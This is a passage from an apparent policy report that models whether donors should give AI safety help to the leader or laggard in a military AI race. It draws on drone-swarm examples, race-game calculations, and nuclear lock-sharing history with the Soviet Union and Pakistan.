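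Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and restraint becomes possible again at a hazard of 0.4. A firm that keeps pace with safety now develops at three-quarters of full speed, so it gives up less by not racing. The effect of safety research therefore depends on whether it makes running ahead of what people understand less dangerous or helps that understanding catch up. But when the hazard grows steadily with the leader's distance ahead of safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

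The result applies only indirectly to a laggard, because in this model making its system safer changes nothing until the laggard catches up.

### Does the argument condemn safety research?

Stafford and colleagues warn about small safety advances that reach states which are holding back because of the danger. They reject the broader claim that an advance is harmful whenever it makes somebody more willing to deploy. Nearly any safety advance has that effect, so almost all safety research would count as harmful, including work that has plainly saved lives. Large advances usually grow out of small ones, so the warning is a reason to think about when to share results with a rival, but a poor reason to stop producing them.

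Safety research can still reduce risk while everyone is racing. In Gan's scenario of three racing laboratories, each spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The reduction is worthwhile, but the shared limit on capability research described earlier lowers the risk far more.

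People may also respond to danger less than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 90 percent or 60 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had a 50 percent chance of a setback when the maximum was 90 percent and a 34 percent chance when it was 60 percent. Lowering the danger therefore seems to have made the race safer, with no sign that players compensated by taking more risks.

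The players' indifference is surprising, because Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the danger should have affected their choices. They compared four strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, and starting with either one and then copying the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, starting with Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium among them. At 60 percent, always choosing Unsafe and starting with Unsafe before copying are both equilibria. The version of their model that best fits the data includes a lot of random behaviour, and perhaps the players did not work out the odds. A general staff with months to study a weapon might respond more strongly. The players also could not choose to develop nothing, which is the choice that matters most for a waiting laggard.

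*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a theoretical reason to expect no risk compensation. If the risk of a shared catastrophe cancels out of decisions about when to deploy, reducing that risk cannot make anyone deploy sooner. But the risk does not cancel out for a laggard that can avoid a disaster by holding back its own swarm, and such a laggard is the most likely to change its decision when the swarm becomes a little safer.

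## When safety help also speeds up the laggard

The software fix in the previous section made the laggard's swarm less dangerous but no more powerful. Most real safety help also makes a weapon somewhat more powerful, because engineers who learn why it is unsafe often learn how to make it work better too. This capability spillover can determine whether the laggard gambles, even if the danger of deploying stays the same.

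### How safety help turns into performance

The simplest spillover comes from saved time and money. A laggard with a good simulator can test its swarm with fewer engineers and less computing power, and can shift the savings to improving performance. Its gain depends on how much it was spending on safety before.

The formula by Jensen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much safety help could speed up the laggard. Suppose a shared test method doubles the productivity of safety work, and the laggard uses all the benefit to improve performance while keeping its chance of disaster unchanged. The table assumes that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that safety falls in proportion to any rise in performance.

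| Computing power spent on safety before the help | Spent on safety after the help | Gain in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 20% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 1% | 2% |

Safety help speeds up a careful laggard the most, because one that hardly tests its systems has little testing work to save. The careful laggard is probably also the kind that was holding its swarm back.

Tests also uncover faults that limit performance. If a simulator shows that the drones lose contact with one another when jammed, fixing the fault makes them less likely to attack the wrong target and more likely to reach the right one.

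Finally, commanders field a weapon sooner when they trust it. A laggard that had planned two years of field trials might settle the same questions in six months with better tools. Its swarm would be no better, but the leader's head start would shrink by 18 months.

Some researchers aim for this overlap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers give up less performance by choosing them, and notes that some design choices may improve both safety and performance. This is sensible advice for a developer choosing among its own designs, but a donor that follows it when helping a rival will be strengthening that rival on purpose.

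### A stronger weapon now or better prospects later

In the one-step test, a laggard gambles if the danger of an attempt, *d*, is below *qe*(1 − *w*). Spillover can make the laggard more willing to gamble by raising *q*, the chance that an attempt ends the race, or less willing by raising *w*, its chance of winning if it waits. The table shows a laggard with an enmity, *e*, of 0.6 whose swarm has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

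| Effect of spillover | *q* | *w* | Highest danger the laggard accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | Waits |
| Stronger swarm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | Gambles |
| Stronger swarm and better prospects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Waits |

Without spillover, an attempt succeeds only 10 percent of the time. With spillover, the swarm is stronger and the chance rises to 30 percent, and the laggard deploys it even though it is just as dangerous as before. In the last row, the swarm is equally strong, but the laggard has an even chance of winning if it waits, and deploying would risk that chance.

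With the stronger swarm, this laggard waits again once *w* is above one-third. But safety help should also reduce the danger, and if it halves the danger to 10 percent, *w* would have to be above two-thirds. Even catching up would not normally raise *w* that far, since two tied states that both wait each have an even chance of winning. So a laggard whose swarm becomes both safer and stronger will often deploy it, and the donor has to ask whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

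The pattern also appears in a full race under the rules of Stafford and colleagues. The next table uses the earlier example, in which deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge caused a disaster 11 percent of the time and a safer deployment caused one 1 percent of the time. Enmity is now 0.6, and the help changes only the strength of the laggard's basic swarm and how fast the laggard learns.

| Help to the laggard | Chance that its swarm ends the race per attempt | Its chance of moving up a level per period | Its choice | Overall risk |
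|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1% | Waits | about 7% |
| Stronger swarm | 20% | 1% | Gambles | about 34% |
| Stronger swarm and faster learning | 20% | 10% | Waits | about 7% |

The leader deploys its safer version in all three cases. A fairly small improvement in the laggard's swarm raises the overall risk about fivefold, and the laggard would have to learn slightly more than five times as fast to bring the risk back down. Judging by these invented numbers, better prospects may do little to offset the risk from a better weapon.

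Donors can influence which of the two they provide. Debugging the laggard's existing swarm or tuning its sensors mostly raises *q*. Training young engineers or giving them access to basic research mostly raises *w*, because it pays off in later versions. But training can also raise *q*, since a government can assign the new engineers to today's swarm. The leader can also undo the improvement in *w* by hurrying when it sees the gap close.

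### When openness makes a weak laggard capable

Stafford and colleagues consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep technical secrets from each other, because breaking into computer networks has become easier than defending them. This openness could make a race between bitter rivals safer by making them evenly matched. But it can also make a laggard that was too weak to compete able to do so, which Stafford and colleagues warn could dramatically increase the risk.

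Help that stops halfway can therefore leave the race at its most dangerous point, where a bitter laggard is strong enough to gamble but still too far behind the leader to be careful.

This is a practical problem because the donor may not control when the help stops. A change of government or a border clash could end the programme after the laggard has a better swarm but before its engineers understand it well.

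Sharing capability can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For example, a leader might share advances in medical AI with a laggard that gives up armed swarms. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but if technological leadership is very valuable, it works only when the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. The leader also has to choose discoveries that would be of little use to a laggard that later broke the pact.

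### How much different assurance methods give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines cooperation on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each area, it considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities generally, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. It judges verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but does not advise against cooperating on the other two.

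The table applies their reasoning to the drone swarm. They did not assess robustness training or interpretability as separate areas, so the ratings for those two are based only on how the methods work.

| Method | How it could strengthen the laggard's swarm | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns engineers about faults that their own system may share | Low |
| Test standards | Save a less experienced team from designing poor tests | Low |
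| Verification tools | May uncover properties that the developers did not know about | Low to moderate |
| Interpretability | Helps engineers work out why the swarm makes mistakes | Moderate, but hard to predict |
| Capability evaluations | Include techniques for getting the best performance out of a system | Moderate to high |
| Robustness training | Makes the swarm harder to jam or deceive | High |

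Incident reporting and test standards give away little because they mostly put existing knowledge into a common form. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Two hostile militaries would still have to be selective about what they share, since a detailed report of how jamming confused a swarm would also show the other side how to defeat it. Another drawback is that states and companies use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

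Verification tools check existing claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a system, and doing so doesn't improve the system. *Formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is a partial exception because it can reveal properties that the developers had missed. However, Bucknall and colleagues consider present methods inadequate for complex autonomous agents that interact with people, so these methods would be of limited use for a swarm.

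This suggests a tradeoff for the donor, because methods with little spillover may also do little for safety. Confirming that a rival has kept its promise about computing power doesn't stop its drones from mistaking a patrol for an attack. The tools that would prevent that mistake improve the drones' perception and judgement, which also makes them better weapons.

Evaluations are riskier to share than some kinds of safety help and less risky than others. Some tests include *elicitation techniques*, which get a system to perform at its best so that testers do not underestimate it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of instructing a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some models. Even a test without such techniques can help a rival, because a numerical score for a dangerous capability gives its engineers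 a target. Software for running tests and methods for testing the systems that monitor an AI are both safer to share than elicitation techniques.

*Robustness training* exposes a system to the disturbances and tricks it may meet in use. This is largely a safety measure for a civilian product, but the disturbances a weapon meets include the enemy's defences. Training that stops a jammed swarm from attacking the wrong people therefore also stops jamming from working as a defence. A donor probably could not provide one benefit without the other.

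*Interpretability* research tries to work out how a trained system reaches its decisions. It could show that a swarm recognises missile launchers mainly by the roads they are parked on. The laggard's engineers might then fix the fault and have a stronger swarm, or conclude that the swarm is not fit for use. A donor cannot easily predict which.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a later statement by scientists from several countries, is more optimistic. It says that certain safety advances offer a "minimal competitive edge" and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its examples include certain risk evaluations, and it cites Bucknall and colleagues, although they had judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas.

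The aviation comparison also works less well for weapons. Airbus does not suffer when Boeing's aircraft become more reliable, and may even benefit if passengers feel safer about flying. But a more reliable enemy swarm leaves a state worse off, unless the accidents prevented would have harmed that state more than facing a stronger enemy does.

### Coded locks for the Soviet Union

Nuclear weapons offer the closest historical test of safety help between armed rivals. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without the right code. It protects against theft and against officers who act without orders.

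Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses such locks to study when states help their rivals with nuclear safety. Bucknall and colleagues, citing it, write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

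More complex safety technology is harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI policy can learn from nuclear weapons, notes that Ding's cases also include failed cooperation. Sharing complex systems requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, and each side risks exposing its secrets. This requires a high degree of trust, which rivals usually lack.

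The review connects this to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". For the swarm, such a lock might require the drones to receive a code before they can attack. A donor could describe the principle in a few pages. Making the lock tamper-resistant on a particular drone would be much harder, and engineers might need to see the drone's hardware and software to do it.

A coded lock seems to have almost no capability spillover, because it does not make a warhead more powerful or accurate. It can even reduce performance, since a commander who has not received the code cannot fire in time. Stafford and colleagues list the use of such locks among decisions that trade military capability against safety.

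But a lock can make weapons easier to deploy. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this increased the danger of "something foolish down the chain of command". A government with reliable locks can place assembled weapons near the front at less risk, because it can keep the codes until it wants the weapons used. In the one-step test, the lock would lower *d* but might also raise *q*, since weapons that are nearby and ready are more likely to be used in time.

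### Aid to Pakistan after 2001

The United States faced the question again with Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan was not a rival, but many American experts considered its arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan coded locks. It decided not to, according to a *New York Times* report by David Sanger and William Broad that Lewis (2007) quotes in *No PALs For Paks*.

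The report describes several obstacles:

- **The law.** Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would violate American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **American secrets.** Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The same concern had kept the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s.
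- **Pakistani distrust.** Pakistan suspected that American technology in its warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable them.

Government scientists tended to favour sharing. They could point to earlier American help to France and Russia on sensitive nuclear security issues, but they did not prevail.

The fear of a kill switch resembles a danger that Bucknall and colleagues see in joint work on AI verification, where a partner might insert a backdoor. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Lewis recalls a similar proposal for nuclear locks in a 1999 op-ed, where a friend argued that the United States should declassify basic information about them. Pakistan could then have built its own locks instead of trusting American parts. The United States had done something close to this with the Soviet Union, and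 declassification would have exposed less than a transfer of working hardware.

Pakistan received other help instead. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* estimates that the United States provided about $100 million in training and equipment, roughly 1 percent of all American assistance to Pakistan over the same period. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, this help included fences, surveillance systems, intrusion detectors and identification systems for nuclear sites, as well as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that a US-financed training centre was behind schedule and that mutual suspicion had hurt cooperation.

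Much of this equipment has little use beyond guarding a site, but any army can also use helicopters and night-vision goggles for other purposes. So the United States refused to share a device that would not have made Pakistan's warheads more powerful, but supplied some equipment that could strengthen its conventional forces. This makes sense if officials worried more about losing their own secrets than about strengthening Pakistan.

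In a race model, a main concern would be that locks would make it easier for Pakistan to deploy its weapons, but this is not among the reasons Lewis quotes. Outside analysts generally believed that Pakistan kept its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime, which delays any launch but also makes a stolen warhead harder to use. Locks might have persuaded its generals that they could safely store the weapons assembled. India would then have faced an arsenal better protected against terrorists and quicker to use in a crisis.

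### Did the help make either country bolder?

The historical evidence does not show that American help made either recipient take more or fewer risks. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union became calmer after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the fright of the crisis is a much more likely reason than a few basic lock designs. In 1963, the two governments also set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests.

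Pakistan took large risks before the aid began. In 1999, a year after both it and India had tested nuclear weapons, its soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil. In 2011, after the aid had begun, Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile that would be harder to keep under central control in a war. It presented the missile as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid invasion. Risk compensation could also be part of the explanation, if better security made the army more willing to develop such a weapon, but it is hard to believe that fences and intrusion detectors had much to do with it.

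Better evidence would come from how the recipients handled their warheads, but governments keep those details secret. If, soon after receiving help, a country moved warheads closer to its troops, stored more of them assembled or gave more officers access to them, and did so mainly at the sites that had received the help, the help would be a plausible cause.

It is also difficult to show that the help improved safety. Neither country is known to have had an unauthorised nuclear explosion, but that was already true before the help.

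Even full records of the nuclear cases would answer only part of the question. Both countries already had nuclear weapons when the help arrived, so it could not have persuaded them to build their first ones. At most, it could have changed how they stored and used an arsenal they were going to keep anyway. A laggard that has not yet deployed its drone swarm still has to decide whether to deploy it.

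## Which rival should receive the help

Suppose a university in a neutral country finds a cheaper way to make drone swarms safe. It could share the method with the leader, the laggard, both or neither. The best choice depends mainly on whose swarm could cause a disaster, but also on whether the donor cares who wins, as a rival state would and a neutral university may not.

### Four ways to give the same help

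Armstrong and colleagues do not consider safety help, but a small change to their model allows for it. The extension below was calculated for this report and is only an illustration.

Without help, a team's score falls by 1 for each unit of safety. Help reduces that loss to *k*, so a recipient's score is *c* − *ks* instead of *c* − *s*. In this example, *k* is 0.8, the gap (Δ) is 0.3, enmity is 0.6, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

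As before, the leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the laggard to undercut it. If the laggard accepts defeat by a leader with safety *s*, it expects a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), or 0.4*s*. If it undercuts the leader, it expects a payoff equal to its own safety. Without help, the limit on the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, or 0.50.

Help to the laggard lets it win with more safety than before. It has to keep *k* times its safety below *s* − Δ, so it can go almost as high as (*s* − Δ)/*k*. Undercutting the leader is then worthwhile if

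$$\frac{s-\Delta}{k} > s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{1-k(1-e)}$$

The leader's limit falls to 0.3/0.68, or about 0.44. If the leader stayed at 0.50, the laggard could beat it with a safety of almost 0.25, which is better than the 0.20 the laggard expects from accepting defeat.

Help to the leader means that its precautions lower its score by only *ks*. The laggard then has to go below *ks* − Δ to win, and undercutting is worthwhile if

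$$ks-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{k-1+e}$$

This raises the leader's limit to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

If both sides get help, the laggard must keep *k* times its safety below *ks* − Δ, so its safety must be below *s* − Δ/*k*. This is the original race with a wider gap, 0.375 instead of 0.3. The leader's limit is Δ/(*ke*) = 0.3/0.48 = 0.625.

| Who gets the help | Leader's highest sustainable safety | With these numbers | Disaster risk |
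|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Δ/*e* | 0.50 | 50% |
| Laggard | Δ/(1 − *k*(1 − *e*)) | 0.44 | 56% |
| Leader | Δ/(*k* − 1 + *e*) | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both | Δ/(*ke*) | 0.625 | 37.5% |

The laggard loses the race in all four cases. Helping only the laggard raises the risk because it becomes a stronger threat, and the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead. Helping both sides lowers the risk because each side gains less by dropping a precaution, so the leader's technical advantage counts for more.

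The order of the four choices is the same for any *k* below 1 and any enmity between 0 and 1, unless the leader can already reach total safety. With more effective help, the leader reaches total safety at a *k* of 0.7 if it is the only recipient, and at 0.5 if both sides get the help.

In this model, helping the laggard as well as the leader does the least harm when the rivals are most hostile. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk is about 67 percent if neither gets help or only the laggard does, 57 percent if only the leader does, and 58 percent if both do. A very hostile laggard would win by dropping nearly all its precautions, so it benefits little from help that makes precautions easier to take.

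Capability spillover could make helping both sides riskier than helping neither. This would happen if the laggard learned more from the safety method than the leader did, and the gap between them shrank to less than 0.24.

### When the laggard's own swarm is the danger

The ranking changes if the laggard also deploys its swarm and either side can start a war by accident. Safety help to the laggard then directly removes some of the danger, an effect the first calculation leaves out.

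Suppose the laggard will field its swarm whatever the donor does, and help cuts the chance that the swarm causes a disaster from 50% to 10%. The table uses the leader's safety levels from the first calculation and treats the two sides' accidents as independent.

| Who gets the help | Risk if only the winner can cause a disaster | Risk if the laggard's swarm can too |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 75% |
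| Laggard | 56% | 60% |
| Leader | 25% | 62.5% |
| Both | 37.5% | 44% |

Helping only the laggard is now slightly better than helping only the leader, and helping both is better than either. The first result requires help that multiplies the laggard's chance of avoiding disaster by more than 1.7, which is impossible if its swarm already avoids disaster 60 percent of the time. Helping both is better than helping only the leader if the help raises that chance by more than a fifth.

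The calculation probably understates the risks in every row because it leaves out the loser's accidents. Trager and his co-authors found that both sides usually choose less safety when those accidents count too.

The race model by Stafford and colleagues can reverse the ranking more sharply. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.9, cutting the laggard's danger from 11 to 5 percent cut the overall risk in half, from about 41 percent. If a donor instead made the leader's swarm perfectly safe, the overall risk would fall only to about 37 percent (calculated from the model's rules).

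All of this assumes that the laggard deploys its swarm with or without help. If it would otherwise hold the swarm back, safety help could lead it to deploy, and this risk compensation could make helping the leader look better again.

### Subsidies for computing power

Jensen and colleagues studied the choice of recipient in more detail, but the help in their model is a discount on computing power, which the recipient can use for safety or performance.

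Safety in their model follows the formula given in the opening section. Performance, *p*, follows a similar one:

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

Here *X*ₚ is the computing power used for performance, *B* is how productive that computing power is, and β is how quickly performance grows with *X*ₚ. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If the leader's *B* is twice the laggard's and both use the same *X*ₚ, the leader wins two times in three.

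The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, unless there is a disaster, in which case each side loses *d*. Both sides also pay for their computing power whatever happens. Ignoring that expense, a disaster loss of *d* corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + *d*) on this scale, so a side that fears disaster less is in effect a more hostile rival. For example, enmity is 0.5 when *d* is 1 and about 0.33 when *d* is 2.

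Jensen and colleagues combine the two sides' risks in two ways. In their main version, each side can cause a disaster independently, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the two sides' chances of not causing one. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster.

The choice between these versions greatly changes the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader wins two-thirds of the time and would avoid disaster 90 percent of the time, while the laggard would avoid it only half the time. If either side can cause a disaster, the risk is 55 percent. If only the winner can, it is about 23 percent, because the laggard usually loses.

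The equations have no neat general solution, so the researchers used a computer program that finds each side's best response to the other's previous choice and repeats this until neither side wants to change. They then checked each claim at many combinations of settings, concentrating on those they thought most plausible. They acknowledge that this does not prove the claims, and a combination they did not try could be an exception.

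### One overwhelming advantage

The second of their four claims is that a large enough discount on computing power for one side can make disaster as unlikely as the donor wishes, provided that disaster is worse than losing. As the discount grows, the other side's chance of competing falls almost to zero, so the recipient can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety.

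A small discount on one side's computing power can reduce safety. Unless the safety-performance tradeoff (θ) is fairly shallow, safety first falls as the discount grows, and recovers only when the discount becomes very large. In an informal summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen notes that a small advantage for one side can be especially dangerous because the other may still be able to catch up by trading safety for performance.

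The claim applies to either recipient, so in principle a donor could make the race safe by helping the laggard enough to put it far in front. Similarly, in the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, if help reduced the laggard's loss of score per unit of safety to less than 0.1, the laggard could take every precaution and still win. The leader could beat it only by cutting its own safety to below 0.4, and would be better off losing to a perfectly safe rival. But the more dangerous outcome, in which the leader wins by skipping precautions, would still be possible.

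Help on that scale is hard to imagine between military rivals, and the leader would probably try to stop it. Jensen and colleagues also note that their claim depends on a fixed prize. If better performance is worth having for its own sake, a side with no serious rival may keep trading safety for it. For example, a state might want a faster swarm to use against other enemies.

### The stronger side or the weaker side

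For smaller discounts, which side should receive the help depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues' third claim concerns two sides that differ only in *B*, how productively they turn computing power into performance. The more productive side corresponds to the leader.

If either side can cause a disaster, it is better to help the laggard when θ is low and the leader when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause one, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1. At −1, doubling a system's performance would also double its odds of avoiding disaster, so any weapon with a real tradeoff between safety and performance has a θ above −1. Helping the leader was also best in the four-way comparison when only the winner could cause a disaster.

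A discount lets the recipient buy more of everything, and the rival then responds to the change in the gap between them. When θ is low, both sides are willing to spend on safety, and the main concern is that a larger lead will push the laggard to cut corners. Helping the laggard avoids this. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety. Helping the leader widens its lead and takes some pressure off it, while a laggard with cheaper computing power would still have a strong incentive to cut corners.

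One of their charts compares four policies when the leader is twice as productive and a discount halves the price of computing power. With a moderately steep tradeoff, giving the discount only to the leader is the safest policy. With a very steep one, giving no discount is safest, and giving it only to the leader is second safest. With a shallow tradeoff, the best policy depends on the exact value of θ and on who can cause the disaster.

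For a drone swarm, the tradeoff may be steeper for some performance gains than for others. Longer-lasting batteries would barely make the swarm harder to control. Faster target selection leaves less time for checks, so the tradeoff there is probably steep. If a donor knew that the laggard wanted computing power for faster targeting, it would have a reason to withhold that computing power.

### The more careful side is not always the better choice

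Jensen and colleagues found that helping whichever rival takes safety more seriously can backfire, and that the outcome depends on what "more seriously" means.

The fourth claim is about sides that disagree on how hard safety is to achieve. One thinks safety work is so productive that a little will do, and the other thinks it has to spend more. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, helping the side that thinks safety is hard is safer. In the example given, that side is right and its rival is overconfident. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, helping the rival can be safer. The claim also fails if either side, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

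In an appendix, the sides agree about how hard safety is but differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In one example, one side's *d* is twice the other's, and either side can cause a disaster. A discount for the side that fears disaster less produces more safety at every value of θ shown.

This is because the less fearful side responds more strongly to competition. If the careful side gets the discount, its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up, and the careful side may be unable to make up for this by being even safer. If the less fearful side gets the discount, it no longer has to compete so hard and can spend more on safety. Its careful rival falls behind but won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

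This is not a general rule. When Jensen and colleagues made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the more fearful side became better at high values of θ. When they kept the original settings but let only the winner cause a disaster, helping the less fearful side was better only at moderately high values of θ.

A donor should be wary of acting on the result even where it holds. If governments learned that outsiders help whichever side fears disaster less, each would have a reason to appear reckless. The model leaves this out because it assumes that each side knows how much the other fears disaster and cannot fake its own attitude.

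### Why a discount differs from safety help

In Jensen and colleagues' model, assurance methods would raise *A*, the productivity of safety work, or lower θ, rather than change the price of computing power. The researchers leave the sharing of such insights between competitors to future work, so their claims do not directly address which competitor should get a test method.

Some of the reasoning should still apply, because safety help also changes how hard the two sides compete. Widening the gap may calm the leader and alarm the laggard, as a discount on computing power would. The finding that giving no help is best when the tradeoff is steep is less likely to carry over. It arises because recipients use some of their cheap computing power to build stronger systems, and safety cannot keep up. A recipient of a better test method can also move money from testing to performance, but only as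 much as it was spending on testing.

The model also assumes that both sides always compete, so it leaves out laggards that are holding off on deployment. Those are the laggards that safety help is most likely to tempt into deploying.

### Helping one side pull away or the other catch up

Stafford and colleagues considered what other countries might do about a desperate laggard. In their example, hostility between the United States and China has grown, and one of them leads in a type of autonomous weapon. The other is willing to deploy its best version before learning how to reduce the danger. Their model suggests that other countries could make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

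Helping the leader and helping the laggard each work only if the help goes far enough. Too little help for the leader is as risky as too little for the laggard, because a leader that pulls only slightly ahead may make its rival more desperate. Even a large lead may not work, since some bitter rivals will not give up however far behind they are.

Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for caution about helping a laggard catch up. In their model, the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, so a donor that speeds up the rival may end the pause early. The two firms then pause together unless they are too far ahead of safety knowledge, in which case they race.

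Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to change the gap. Even from other countries' point of view, it may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying the weapon. They think their analysis is mainly useful for identifying dangerous moments, when governments should consider every available policy.

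The model supports their preference for reducing enmity. Unlike narrowing the gap or making a weapon safer, lowering enmity never raises the overall risk, at least in the safest equilibrium.

In the four-way comparison, helping both sides has the same effect on the leader's safety as reducing the laggard's enmity by a fifth, from 0.6 to 0.48. Help can also change enmity. If helping the laggard reduced its enmity from 0.6 to 0.5, the disaster risk would return to the original 50 percent, and any further drop in enmity would make the race safer than it was without help. If helping only the leader angered the laggard enough to raise its enmity to 0.8, the whole benefit would disappear.

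But reducing enmity between states usually takes years. A government weeks from fielding an untested swarm is unlikely to change its plans because of a new forum for dialogue. In such an emergency, a technical fix may be the only thing that can arrive in time.

### Help with conditions

A donor can also attach conditions to its help. Jensen suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a simple price change. For the swarm, a donor might supply a simulator for as long as the recipient lets inspectors see the test results. The condition gives the recipient a reason to use the help for safety. But a military may refuse to show outsiders where its weapon fails.

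Stafford and Trager suggest, without modelling it, that an outsider concerned with safety could offer to help whichever competitor is safest. Each side would know that cutting corners might bring help to its rival. If this threat worked, the outsider might never have to help anyone, much as a lobbyist can influence a politician by being ready to fund an opponent. But the threat has to be believable, and an outsider that cares about safety may hesitate to carry it out if that would make the race more dangerous.

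In the pact from *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard leaves the race in return for other technology. The leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. In one of the paper's charts, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three or more ahead has too little to fear to keep sharing. Other settings allow a wider range of gaps, and if ordinary discoveries are worth little, any large enough gap will prevent a race. Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works, because the gap keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay, and the laggard can foresee this. Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear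 technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Several of those states were close enough to building a bomb for the nuclear powers to take their demands seriously.

### When the donor is also a competitor

A neutral body may care only about preventing a disaster. A leading state also cares about staying ahead, so it may refuse to give the laggard help that would make the world safer. If the leading state has a new test method, "helping the leader" means keeping the method to itself.

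In the original four-way comparison, the leader wins in every case, so it would rank the choices as a neutral body would. Their rankings start to differ when help might allow the laggard to win. The leader then gains from helping only if the fall in disaster risk is greater than its enmity multiplied by the rise in its chance of losing.

The table uses the earlier example of two rivals with an enmity of 0.9. It compares a repair, which turns avoided disasters into victories for the laggard, with a fail-safe, which turns them into harmless failures. Both cut the laggard's danger from 11 to 5 percent per attempt. The leader's expected loss is the disaster risk plus 0.9 times the leader's chance of defeat.

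| Help to the laggard | Overall disaster risk | Leader's chance of defeat | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 11% | 0.51 |
| Repair | 20% | 32% | 0.49 |
| Fail-safe | 25% | 14% | 0.38 |

A neutral body would choose the repair, which halves the disaster risk. The leader gains almost nothing from the repair, because it mostly replaces disasters with defeats, which the leader considers nearly as bad at an enmity of 0.9. The leader would much prefer the fail-safe, although the overall disaster risk is higher with it. Fewer attempts settle the race under the fail-safe, so the race lasts longer and leaves more time for a disaster.

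American policy advice reflects the leader's concerns. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own protection, as it did with coded locks for nuclear weapons, but warns against advancing China's AI capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on subjects such as incident reporting and risk-management procedures. That would protect the American lead, but procedures alone may do little for a laggard that doesn't know why its swarm attacks the wrong targets.

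Although the comparison covers four options, in practice a neutral body can often choose only between helping both sides and helping neither. A university that publishes its method helps both, and one that gives it to a single military will soon stop looking neutral. Helping both always lowered the risk in the two calculations above, but this might not hold if the laggard was waiting to deploy.

Independent organisations can sometimes keep contacts open when governments cannot. In 2016, the United States and China jointly opened a training and research centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation between them in this field, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks, part of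 a series that began in 2018. Such meetings let specialists exchange ideas about safety, but a military would still need its government's approval to use those ideas.

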